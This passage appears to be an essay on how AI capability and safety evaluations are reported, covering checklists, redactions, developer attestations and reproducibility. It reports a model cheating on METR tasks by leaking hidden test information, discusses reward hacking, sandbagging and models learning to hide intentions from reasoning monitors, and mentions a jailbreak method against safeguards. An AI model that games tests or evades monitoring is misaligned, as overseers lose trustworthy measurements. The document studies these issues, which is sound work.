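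| Model | The released model with its safeguards switched off; no refusals |
| Elicitation | Standard prompts, no extra tools, at most 8,000 tokens per answer |
| Result | Average of 47.3% over ten runs (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%); best run 68.8% |
| Result with more help | 63.7% (58.9% to 68.5%) with a better harness, a larger budget and the best of five answers |
| Human comparison | 15 biologists with doctorates, recruited through a professional network, with eight hours, internet access and bonuses for high scores: 62% (51.7% to 72.3%) |
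| Conclusion | The model is below the danger threshold, mainly because of this test and a study with novices |
| What would have changed it | An average of 60% or more under standard elicitation |
| Outlook | The next model will probably reach 60% |
| Review | Two weeks to consider the results; three of eight team members disagreed with the conclusion |

The bare sentence is true, and chance is unlikely to explain the 14.7-point gap. The two intervals imply standard errors of about 2.7 and 5.3 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.7² + 5.3²) ≈ 5.9 points. The gap is about 2.5 times that.

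But with more help the model scored 63.7%, above both the experts' average and the threshold the developer had set for ruling out danger. The developer didn't count this result because its rule covered only standard elicitation. That might be defensible, since keeping the best of five answers overstates how much the model would help a novice who couldn't tell which answer was best. A regulator who reads the full entry instead of the bare sentence can question the developer about this choice.

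### What OpenAI's playbook adds

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM mainly for tests in which a model answers questions. In many newer tests, a model uses tools and works through a task in many steps, so the harness and budget affect the result much more. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 addresses these tests and recommends that evaluators state what type of claim they want to support, because the right harness depends on the claim.

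To show the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in its simulated hacking environments when the harness kept the important details of earlier work as the task grew longer.

An evaluator who wants to compare models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. METR does this with its time-horizon tests. When it switched to new testing software, it retested models so that a change in the software would not look like a change in the models. A fair comparison may still understate what each model could do with a harness built for it.

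An evaluator who tries only simple prompts can show at most that the safeguards resist simple prompts. To support a broader claim, the evaluator has to attack the safeguards as a serious adversary would. UK AISI's experts, for example, found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI supplied, then built a harness to apply the method automatically.

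Claims about safeguards have become more important. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, notes that companies used to claim their models lacked dangerous abilities. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began saying their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology. The case for releasing such a model depends on its safeguards, and a benchmark of the model's knowledge cannot show whether those safeguards work.

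OpenAI also wants reports to give the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money and, where possible, the expected cost of one success. If an attempt costs $50 and 5% of attempts succeed, a success costs $1,000 on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though the success rate sounds low.

The playbook's other main addition is a list of validity checks. Evaluators should report how they looked for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They should also explain how any confirmed cases affected the score. A task is broken if, for example, a necessary file is missing or the answer key is wrong.

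OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. It asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding product, because many people will use the models there. This makes sense for estimating what OpenAI's models can do. Codex would be a less obvious choice for comparing them with a competitor's models, although OpenAI suggests using its open-source version for that too. The playbook also does not specify how evaluators should test claims about misaligned behaviour.

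### One model with three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, shows how much a result can depend on one validity check. The evaluation reports a time horizon, which is the length of software task at which the model would succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this figure measures human working time, not how long the model can keep running.

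METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to slip in code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same data.

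| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | What a reader given only this estimate might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model can do about a day and a half of skilled work, so progress is steady |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model can do nearly two weeks of full-time work, a large jump |
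| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model can do more than six weeks of full-time work and could run whole projects alone |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and the result is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the attempts out left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the top of the interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work.

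GPT-5.4's reward hacking had raised the same problem on a smaller scale. The choice of rule changed the result by a factor of about two for GPT-5.4 and at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who saw only the usual figures, about 6 hours for GPT-5.4 and 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, would not see how much more the measurement now depends on catching the model cheating. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate also partly reflects the test.

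METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. If a summary put "11.3 hours" next to that conclusion, readers would assume the number supported it.

### Who did the testing

STREAM and the playbook cover little about the evaluator. *Audit Cards* fills much of this gap with a template based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. The template has evaluators report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also has them justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

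Going by the interviews, people in the field mostly judge evaluators informally, by reputation and earlier work. A regulator or customer outside the field doesn't know those reputations, so they need the facts behind them in writing.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol contains many of those facts. It lists what OpenAI gave METR: the final model and a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to the Codex harness, and updated answers to questions about risk. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text. METR understood that the review would cover only confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A reader who knew only the test's technical details could easily have given it too much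 weight.

Few earlier reports disclosed as much. *Audit Cards* scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how evaluators were selected and paid. Only three reports gave any detail on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and this was usually about the people who took the test for comparison, not the evaluators. None stated what changes to the model would make the findings out of date.

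### How published reports measure up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, and the full team of three then settled disagreements. The team also invited the companies to object. All three team members had helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores show which details they had chosen to publish without its guidance.

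If each criterion is scored by its best example in any report, the developers together at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight. No developer came close to that on a single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. None of the developers met the other seven criteria for any test. For example, none gave sample questions, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have changed their conclusions.

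Some of these omissions could seriously mislead a reader. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the new model looked somewhat better. When the analysts added human scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation later, so OpenAI could not have followed it. Still, it would have helped to explain how the easier format might affect the scores, as OpenAI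 did clearly for another test it had changed.

Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but did not publish any of the questions, so readers could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had to recall facts or make plans.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of its AI Safety Index, found uneven reporting of elicitation in July 2025. Several developers had reported no tests. One had used a different counting rule for each subject. In hacking, it counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, in AI self-improvement it often allowed a single attempt, and in biology it took the consensus of 32 answers. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12) of solving a task within 12 independent attempts. Anyone who compared the hacking and self-improvement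 scores without knowing the rules could badly misjudge which ability was stronger.

The November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic with running its final safety tests on the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released. It also noted that Anthropic had tested for biological but not chemical risks. A reader who saw only the usual joint heading "chemical and biological" might assume that Anthropic had tested for both.

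The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure of openness, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and business. The average was 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that it rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40. The average can fall because the companies or questions change, as well as because companies disclose less. On evaluations specifically, the 2025 edition found that companies tend to publish results but are weaker on methods, outside involvement, reproducibility and whether test questions had appeared in the training data.

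These findings are from 2025, and reporting may have improved since. The analysts who applied STREAM had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives confidence intervals, the effect of different scoring rules and the terms of access, and SecureBio identified the checkpoint it tested. But both reports come from external evaluators. Nobody appears to have scored the developers' own 2026 system cards against STREAM, so it is unclear whether they now include the sample questions and falsifying conditions that all three companies left out in 2025.

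### Objections to detailed reporting

Some details could help an attacker, such as how evaluators got around safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold such details without losing points if they share them with an independent body that attests to them. Developers can also black out a pathogen's name in a sample question and still show how hard the question is. Publishing one question carries little risk of contamination. These answers to the risks of disclosure seem adequate for sample questions but are weaker for elicitation, where the withheld details may be what a reader most needs and companies may also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

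A more practical worry is how much work reporting takes. Developers write system cards under pressure to release, and *Audit Cards* concedes that thorough reporting could burden small evaluators and urgent tests. McCaslin and colleagues reply that evaluators can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template. Details common to several tests need to appear only once. An evaluator that ran the test carefully should already have most of the information. New experiments, such as a comparison with recruited experts, take the most work, but STREAM accepts a good explanation for not doing them. An evaluator with four days will still have to choose between more testing and more writing, but it can record its budget and the model version in minutes.

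A checklist can also become a routine that people complete without thinking. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits of AI companies could turn into a "checkbox exercise". McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they would ask whether a report gives the question-writers' experience in the field, rather than whether it describes how the developer made the test. Specific questions make empty answers easier to spot, but they can't show whether the work was any good. An evaluator could truthfully write that it had checked for reward hacking after skimming a few transcripts. If METR had done that with GPT-5.6 Sol, it might have missed much of the cheating and published a far higher estimate in a report that looked just as complete.

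A checklist also cannot stop someone from filling in false answers. *Audit Cards* acknowledges this and notes that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. A detailed record helps investigators because they can check a specific statement about the model version or the number of runs against the developer's logs.

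## Disclosing what was redacted and what the developer only asserted

A report can describe every test in detail and still rest on information its readers will never see. Some of this is evidence that the evaluator saw but is not allowed to publish, such as data on how a developer trains its models, and readers rely on the evaluator to have judged it well. The rest is information that the evaluator never saw and accepted on the developer's word, so readers rely on the developer to have known the truth and told it. A report should disclose both, because otherwise readers cannot tell what the evaluator found from what it was told.

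### What a redaction summary tells readers

In a redaction summary, the evaluator states whether the developer removed anything from the report and whether the conclusions depend on it. Some evaluators have agreed to terms that prevent them from disclosing this. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood piloted an embedded evaluation at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so a reader of the summary can't tell how much OpenAI removed. The evaluators did at least disclose this restriction, and they said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

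In the mildest kind of redaction summary, the evaluator says that nothing important is missing. METR did this for its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that it had withheld some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI, and details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered. He said that none of this had affected the conclusions. His list is more useful than the assurance alone. The extra extracts are probably more examples of what the report already describes, but the checklist concerns facts that METR took on OpenAI's word, so a careful reader might want to know more about it.

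An outside evaluator who has read the redacted passages can also give readers an opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable. METR (2025) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic showed METR both the full and redacted drafts, and METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance.

If important evidence is missing, the evaluator can describe it in general terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with a statement that the text describes every redaction important to the conclusions. Readers don't see the evidence, but they know what kind it was and which conclusion it supported. When a lot of evidence is missing, a table can list what the evaluator could and could not discuss. METR used one in another report, published the same day,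 about how fast AI research is speeding up at Anthropic.

A redaction summary covers only what somebody removed from a draft, so a report with no redactions can still omit evidence that the developer left out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. The report still rested largely on non-public evidence, and METR had not reviewed the decision to leave that evidence out.

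Most redaction summaries also omit whether the missing evidence would make a reader more or less worried. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty and called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. An evaluator could warn readers of such a difference, without revealing any figures, by stating that the private text expressed less confidence than the public one.

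### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

The table is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to find out how much AI speeds up AI research and development. If AI systems greatly speed up work on their successors, extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly.

METR carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let METR see measurements from different stages of training, figures on computing power, test scores of unreleased models, and the company's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for future models. METR called this access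 unprecedented.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The difference matters to anyone preparing safeguards, because progress that used to take 12 months would take about 9 months at 1.3 times the old speed, 6 at twice and 4 at three times.

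The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

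METR also tried to work out what caused the acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training computation faster. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. This guess was based partly on informal polls and interviews, in which employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. METR considers such answers hard to interpret. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast, so the twelvefold gain for individuals either did not carry over to the company's progress or was much smaller than they thought.

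METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates of acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

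The redactions affected some conclusions more than others. METR published scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, and Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these scores make the acceleration hard to deny. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Readers can therefore form some opinion of how fast Anthropic has been moving, but it is much harder for them to judge what comes next. METR saw a substantial risk of even faster acceleration because it found no evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress within 12 months. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that its view of them had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view. Outsiders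 have none of that detail, so they should be less confident in METR's conclusion about future acceleration than in the one about past speed.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The public could not weigh this evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach its own conclusions. METR therefore acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

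Comparing the assessment with other evidence is difficult because sources may overlap. An earlier Anthropic system card put the acceleration on the same index at about 1.7, and, as Zvi recounts, newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. The two estimates share much of their data, so the second adds less support than an independent finding of a large speed-up would. A reader can spot this overlap because both documents name the index. When evidence is redacted, a reader may be unable to tell whether METR relied on the same internal figures as an earlier Anthropic statement.

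METR thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in the acceleration, though some disagreement remained. People who change their minds have usually seen something fairly persuasive, so this change gives outsiders some evidence of what the hidden material contains. The evidence would be weaker if METR had expected the acceleration all along.

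### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, responded on the day of publication in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that METR had been completely independent in forming them. He conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that an account of what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons, and he promised that it would publish its own analysis within weeks.

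The safety argument for the redactions is plausible. If a particular way of using AI in research doubled Anthropic's pace, a published description could help less careful developers do the same. But the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. NDTV reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, which would give it a strong reason to protect its methods. McCandlish gave both reasons openly. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions would remain if safety were the only reason.

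Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the November report. Readers might assume that only narrow redactions were allowed, because three weeks earlier Anthropic had announced an arrangement that lets METR publish without approval and with only narrow redactions, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. McCandlish explained that the work for the November report had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. An evaluator with several agreements with one company should state in each report which agreement applies.

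### Public evidence or expert judgement

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She was writing for herself, not for METR, whose assessment appeared six weeks later and did not meet this standard.

According to Cotra, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on various tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' safety claims are mostly too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks that an evaluator who goes into a company to check its claims can verify little, and that evaluators should act more like scientists, producing new evidence and letting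 others examine it.

Cotra accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust an evaluator not to lie. What she wants to avoid is their having to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions as well. If METR reports that a model deceived its users in 30 of 1,000 conversations, a reader has to believe that METR counted honestly. If METR reports only that deception is "not a serious concern", the reader also has to believe that METR drew the line in the right place, and other experts might have drawn it elsewhere. (The numbers are invented.)

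She sees three benefits in publishing the evidence. Companies would learn what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to copy it and find out whether it works for them. They can't easily exchange such details in private, for social and legal reasons, and system cards rarely include enough of them. Scientists outside the companies could join the debate about safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less from rapid progress than the companies' employees, so they would probably weigh speed against safety differently. Outsiders could also scrutinize the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell whether its investigation was competent or just friendly to the company, and a company could get away with choosing a lenient evaluator.

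One argument for confidentiality is that developers show evaluators sensitive material partly because they expect it to stay secret, so a rule that everything must be published would give them a reason to show less. METR says it is valuable for developers to share technical details with outsiders who will not pass them on, and reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures. A publication rule might also discourage companies from looking for problems, because the public would read about everything they found.

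Experts can check claims about confidential information without disclosing it. METR restricts its most sensitive information to small groups of its staff, which limits the damage that a leak or a disloyal employee could do. During METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, Anthropic gave METR additional non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. Readers who trust METR benefited from this process without seeing the confidential evidence.

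Cotra acknowledges that trade secrets and limited staff time make full transparency impossible, and she does not ask for it. She also acknowledges that in one investigation METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code. The disagreement is mostly about which evidence can be withheld without making the conclusion worthless to outsiders.

Cotra's argument is strongest when the evidence is hard to interpret. Little is lost if records that are easy to interpret stay private. Suppose a developer claims that it reviewed every alarm its monitoring system raised in March. An expert who sees the alarms and the reviews can confirm this, and almost any other expert would agree. But the people who saw all the evidence on acceleration still disagreed about what it meant. When an evaluator reports its conclusion from such evidence, readers learn one group's opinion, and another group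 might have reached a different one.

It also matters what others would do with the information. Cotra wants companies to copy each other's safety practices, while McCandlish fears that they would copy each other's research methods. Both can be right because they are mostly talking about different information. A detailed account of how a company monitors its AI agents would help others make theirs safer, though it might also help someone evade the monitoring, while an account of how the company doubled its speed would mainly help others go faster. A developer that cites the danger of helping competitors has a much better case for withholding the second account than the first.

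If publishing the evidence would do real harm, a second independent group could examine it under the same secrecy and report its own estimate. If another organisation had studied the Anthropic data and arrived at 1.3, readers would have learned a lot about how far the result depended on METR's judgement. METR has suggested intermediate forms of disclosure, in which a developer shares information about risks with government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. A developer could also agree to publish the evidence it had redacted after a fixed delay. AI methods change fast, so a description of how a company worked in 2026 may be of little use to its rivals two years later. Publication at that point would be too late to affect decisions made in 2026, but it would show readers whether the evaluator had judged well and how far to trust its next report.

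### Facts taken on the developer's word

An evaluator with access to a model can measure what it does but often cannot see how the developer made it. The evaluator may therefore ask the developer for an attestation, a formal statement that something the evaluator could not test is true. METR did this for GPT-5 with a list of questions it called an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities and its findings from monitoring the model were not misleading.

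METR used an AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning, the text the model writes while working through a problem. This caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But the method only works if the reasoning reflects the model's actual intentions. A developer that penalised a model during training for writing down bad intentions might teach it to leave them out and keep acting on them. An evaluator reading the transcripts would then see harmless reasoning whether or not the model had bad intentions. The evaluator therefore needs the developer to say whether it trained the model this way. It also needs the developer to say whether its own staff have got much better results from the model, which would mean that the evaluator's scores are too low.

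The answers therefore supported a central part of METR's argument, but METR withheld further details of the checklist and its specific language. The wording of an attestation matters because a literally true answer can cover less than readers assume. "We did not train the model to hide its intentions" would still be literally true if training had taught the model to do this by accident. "No training run for this model used its written reasoning to decide rewards" leaves fewer gaps, though it doesn't exclude the possibility that the model learned from text written by an earlier model whose reasoning had been trained. An evaluator who is not allowed to quote the answer can at least state which of these possibilities it excludes.

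METR later made such questions a regular part of its work. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies periodically, partly using information requested from them. It used a questionnaire for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and OpenAI updated its answers for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a single checklist, regular questions let the evaluator ask why a company changed an answer, or why it left one unchanged after changing its training methods, but readers benefit only if the evaluator reports the changes.

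The report on GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that an evaluator's reasoning can rest on what the developer chose to share. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared them, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It also listed not training against the model's written reasoning among OpenAI's good practices. But METR warned that future models with fewer visible faults might simply have learned to evade detection, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to rule this out, because ordinary testing before release could not. Until evaluators have that access, the reassurance depends on how well the developer monitors its models and how willing it is to report what it finds.

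Conversations with employees raise a related problem, because Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation to publish anything from them that it cannot establish independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and others can later hold the company responsible for what it attests to. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide which unproven statements reach the public, and a company will more readily attest to good news. Suppose employees make six favourable and four unfavourable statements that Apollo cannot verify. If OpenAI attests to all six favourable statements but only one unfavourable one, readers will see a ratio of six to one instead of three to two. If its terms allow it, Apollo could partly correct for this by publishing the number of statements that OpenAI declined to attest to, since the number alone would reveal no secrets.

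Attestations vary widely in reliability. The best are made in writing by a named person whose job would let them know the answer, and they explain how that person checked. An attestation is also more reliable if the evaluator has tested part of it. For example, an evaluator who has read a random tenth of the training records and found nothing to contradict the developer has some independent evidence, which an email from the developer alone would not provide. A company that could face legal penalties for a false attestation also has a stronger reason to check before signing.

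### Incomplete records

A developer that hands over a set of records also claims, often implicitly, that the set is complete. That claim can be false even if everyone is honest. METR and Redwood lacked some transcripts until the last visit of their Hugging Face investigation. Neither a redaction summary nor an attestation about training would have warned readers about this gap. OpenAI had not redacted the transcripts from the report, since the investigators did not have them.

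Evaluators can look for such gaps by comparing sources that should agree. If a billing system recorded 1,000 runs by AI agents and the developer supplied transcripts of 940, the evaluator can ask for the other 60. It can also search the developer's database itself instead of accepting files that employees selected. Neither method finds activity that no system recorded, but both make the evaluator less dependent on one employee's judgment of what is relevant. A report should state who selected the records and how the evaluator looked for missing ones. A finding of "no incidents" is much weaker when the developer chose the files and nobody looked for gaps than when it is based on a full search.

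### A model disclosure

An evaluator can declare all of this in one paragraph near the top of its report. The following example is for an imaginary report that concludes a developer's training did not encourage its model to deceive people.

The evaluators worked at the developer from 3 to 28 August and read training records, monitoring reports and test results for two unreleased models. The developer could redact only trade secrets, and the evaluators could disclose that it had done so. It redacted four passages. Three contain further examples and affect no conclusion. The fourth describes how the developer rewards the model on long tasks, and the conclusion about deception depends mainly on it. Four of the five evaluators found this evidence reassuring and one did not. All five consider the redaction justified, and no other outside group has seen the passage. The conclusion also depends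 on a statement that the evaluators could not fully test. The developer's head of training attested in writing on 20 August, after a search of all 90 configuration files, that no training run had used the model's written reasoning to decide rewards. The evaluators checked 12 of the files at random and found nothing that contradicted her. If she is wrong, the monitoring results are not good evidence of honesty. In interviews, employees made three other relevant statements that the developer declined to attest to, and no conclusion relies on them. The developer's staff selected the monitoring reports. The evaluators compared these with the system's log and found 31 missing. The developer supplied 29 and could not find the other two.

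## Making a result repeatable or provable by others

Readers may want somebody to check the facts they are taking on trust. Another team can rerun the test on the same model or test the same claim by a different method. The developer can also supply a cryptographic proof that it ran a stated computation, and outsiders can check that proof without access to the model.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 20 of 40 hacking tasks and concludes that the model could not break into a company's network without help. If a second team reruns the test and also gets about 20, the score was probably not a fluke, a clerical mistake or a fabrication. The conclusion could still be wrong, because a rerun repeats any flaw in the test. If missing files make ten of the tasks impossible, both teams will underestimate the model.

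If a team instead lets the model attack a realistic copy of a company network, flaws in the 40 tasks don't affect its result, so a matching result supports the conclusion more strongly. A different result would be harder to interpret, since the original score may be wrong or the two tests may measure different abilities. A proof supports the conclusion least, because it shows that a particular model gave particular answers to particular prompts, but the prompts may have been poor ones.

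An exact rerun can make a bad result look solid. Researchers who redid Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation raised the score on one set from about 5% to 100%. If they had copied Meta's set-up exactly, they would presumably have got about 5% again. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the think tank RUSI, lists confirming a developer's tests and applying independent methods as separate functions of outside evaluators. An evaluator who writes "independently confirmed" should state which of the two they did.

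### What a second team needs

To repeat a result, a second team needs the same model, and a product name is not enough to identify it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can change what it serves under the same name. It can switch to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights less precisely, shorten the text the model sees, change the hidden instructions, reduce the reasoning budget, or return a stored answer to a similar question. Most of these could change a test score, so the developer has to identify the exact checkpoint and settings and keep them available.

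The team also needs the tasks and everything the model can reach while working on them. A test that lets a model search the live web changes whenever the web does. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents in one evaluation so that others could repeat it. The tools have to be stable too, but some tests use a language model to imitate an email program or a bank, and that model may respond differently each time.

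The teams need to use the same harness, including its prompts, retries and limits on tokens and time, and the same sampling settings. A model usually picks each token at random, favoring likelier ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. Two runs at the same temperature can still produce different text. Even without random choice, rounding differences between computers can change one token and then everything that follows. The teams should therefore compare averages over several runs instead of expecting identical answers.

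Finally, the second team needs the scoring code, including the version and instructions of any AI grader, and the full logs of the original attempts. With the logs, it can trace a disagreement to the tasks that caused it. A developer that follows a detailed reporting checklist will have recorded many of these settings, but the harness itself is much more useful to the second team than a description of it.

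### When two scores really differ

Two careful teams will seldom get exactly the same score. Suppose each team runs 40 tasks drawn at random from the same large pool, and the model solves 50% for one team and 70% for the other. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points.

By convention, researchers treat a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The threshold is about 1.96 standard errors, or 21 points here, so the 20-point gap falls just short. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 points.

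The result does not show that the teams agree either. If the true success rates were 50% and 70%, perhaps because one team had a better harness, the teams would miss the difference slightly more than half the time with 40 tasks each. They would need about 90 tasks each to detect it four times out of five.

The calculation changes if both teams ran the same 40 tasks, because readers can then compare the results task by task. Suppose the team with 70% solved all 20 tasks that the other team solved, plus eight more. If neither set-up were better, each of those eight tasks would be equally likely to favour either team. The chance that all eight would favour the same team is 2 × 0.5^8, or 0.8%, so the difference is probably real. Suppose instead that the team with 70% solved 14 tasks that the other team failed, and failed six that the other team solved. The percentages are the same, but chance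 would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Someone who sees only "50%" and "70%" can't tell which case applies.

### Joint tests by government institutes

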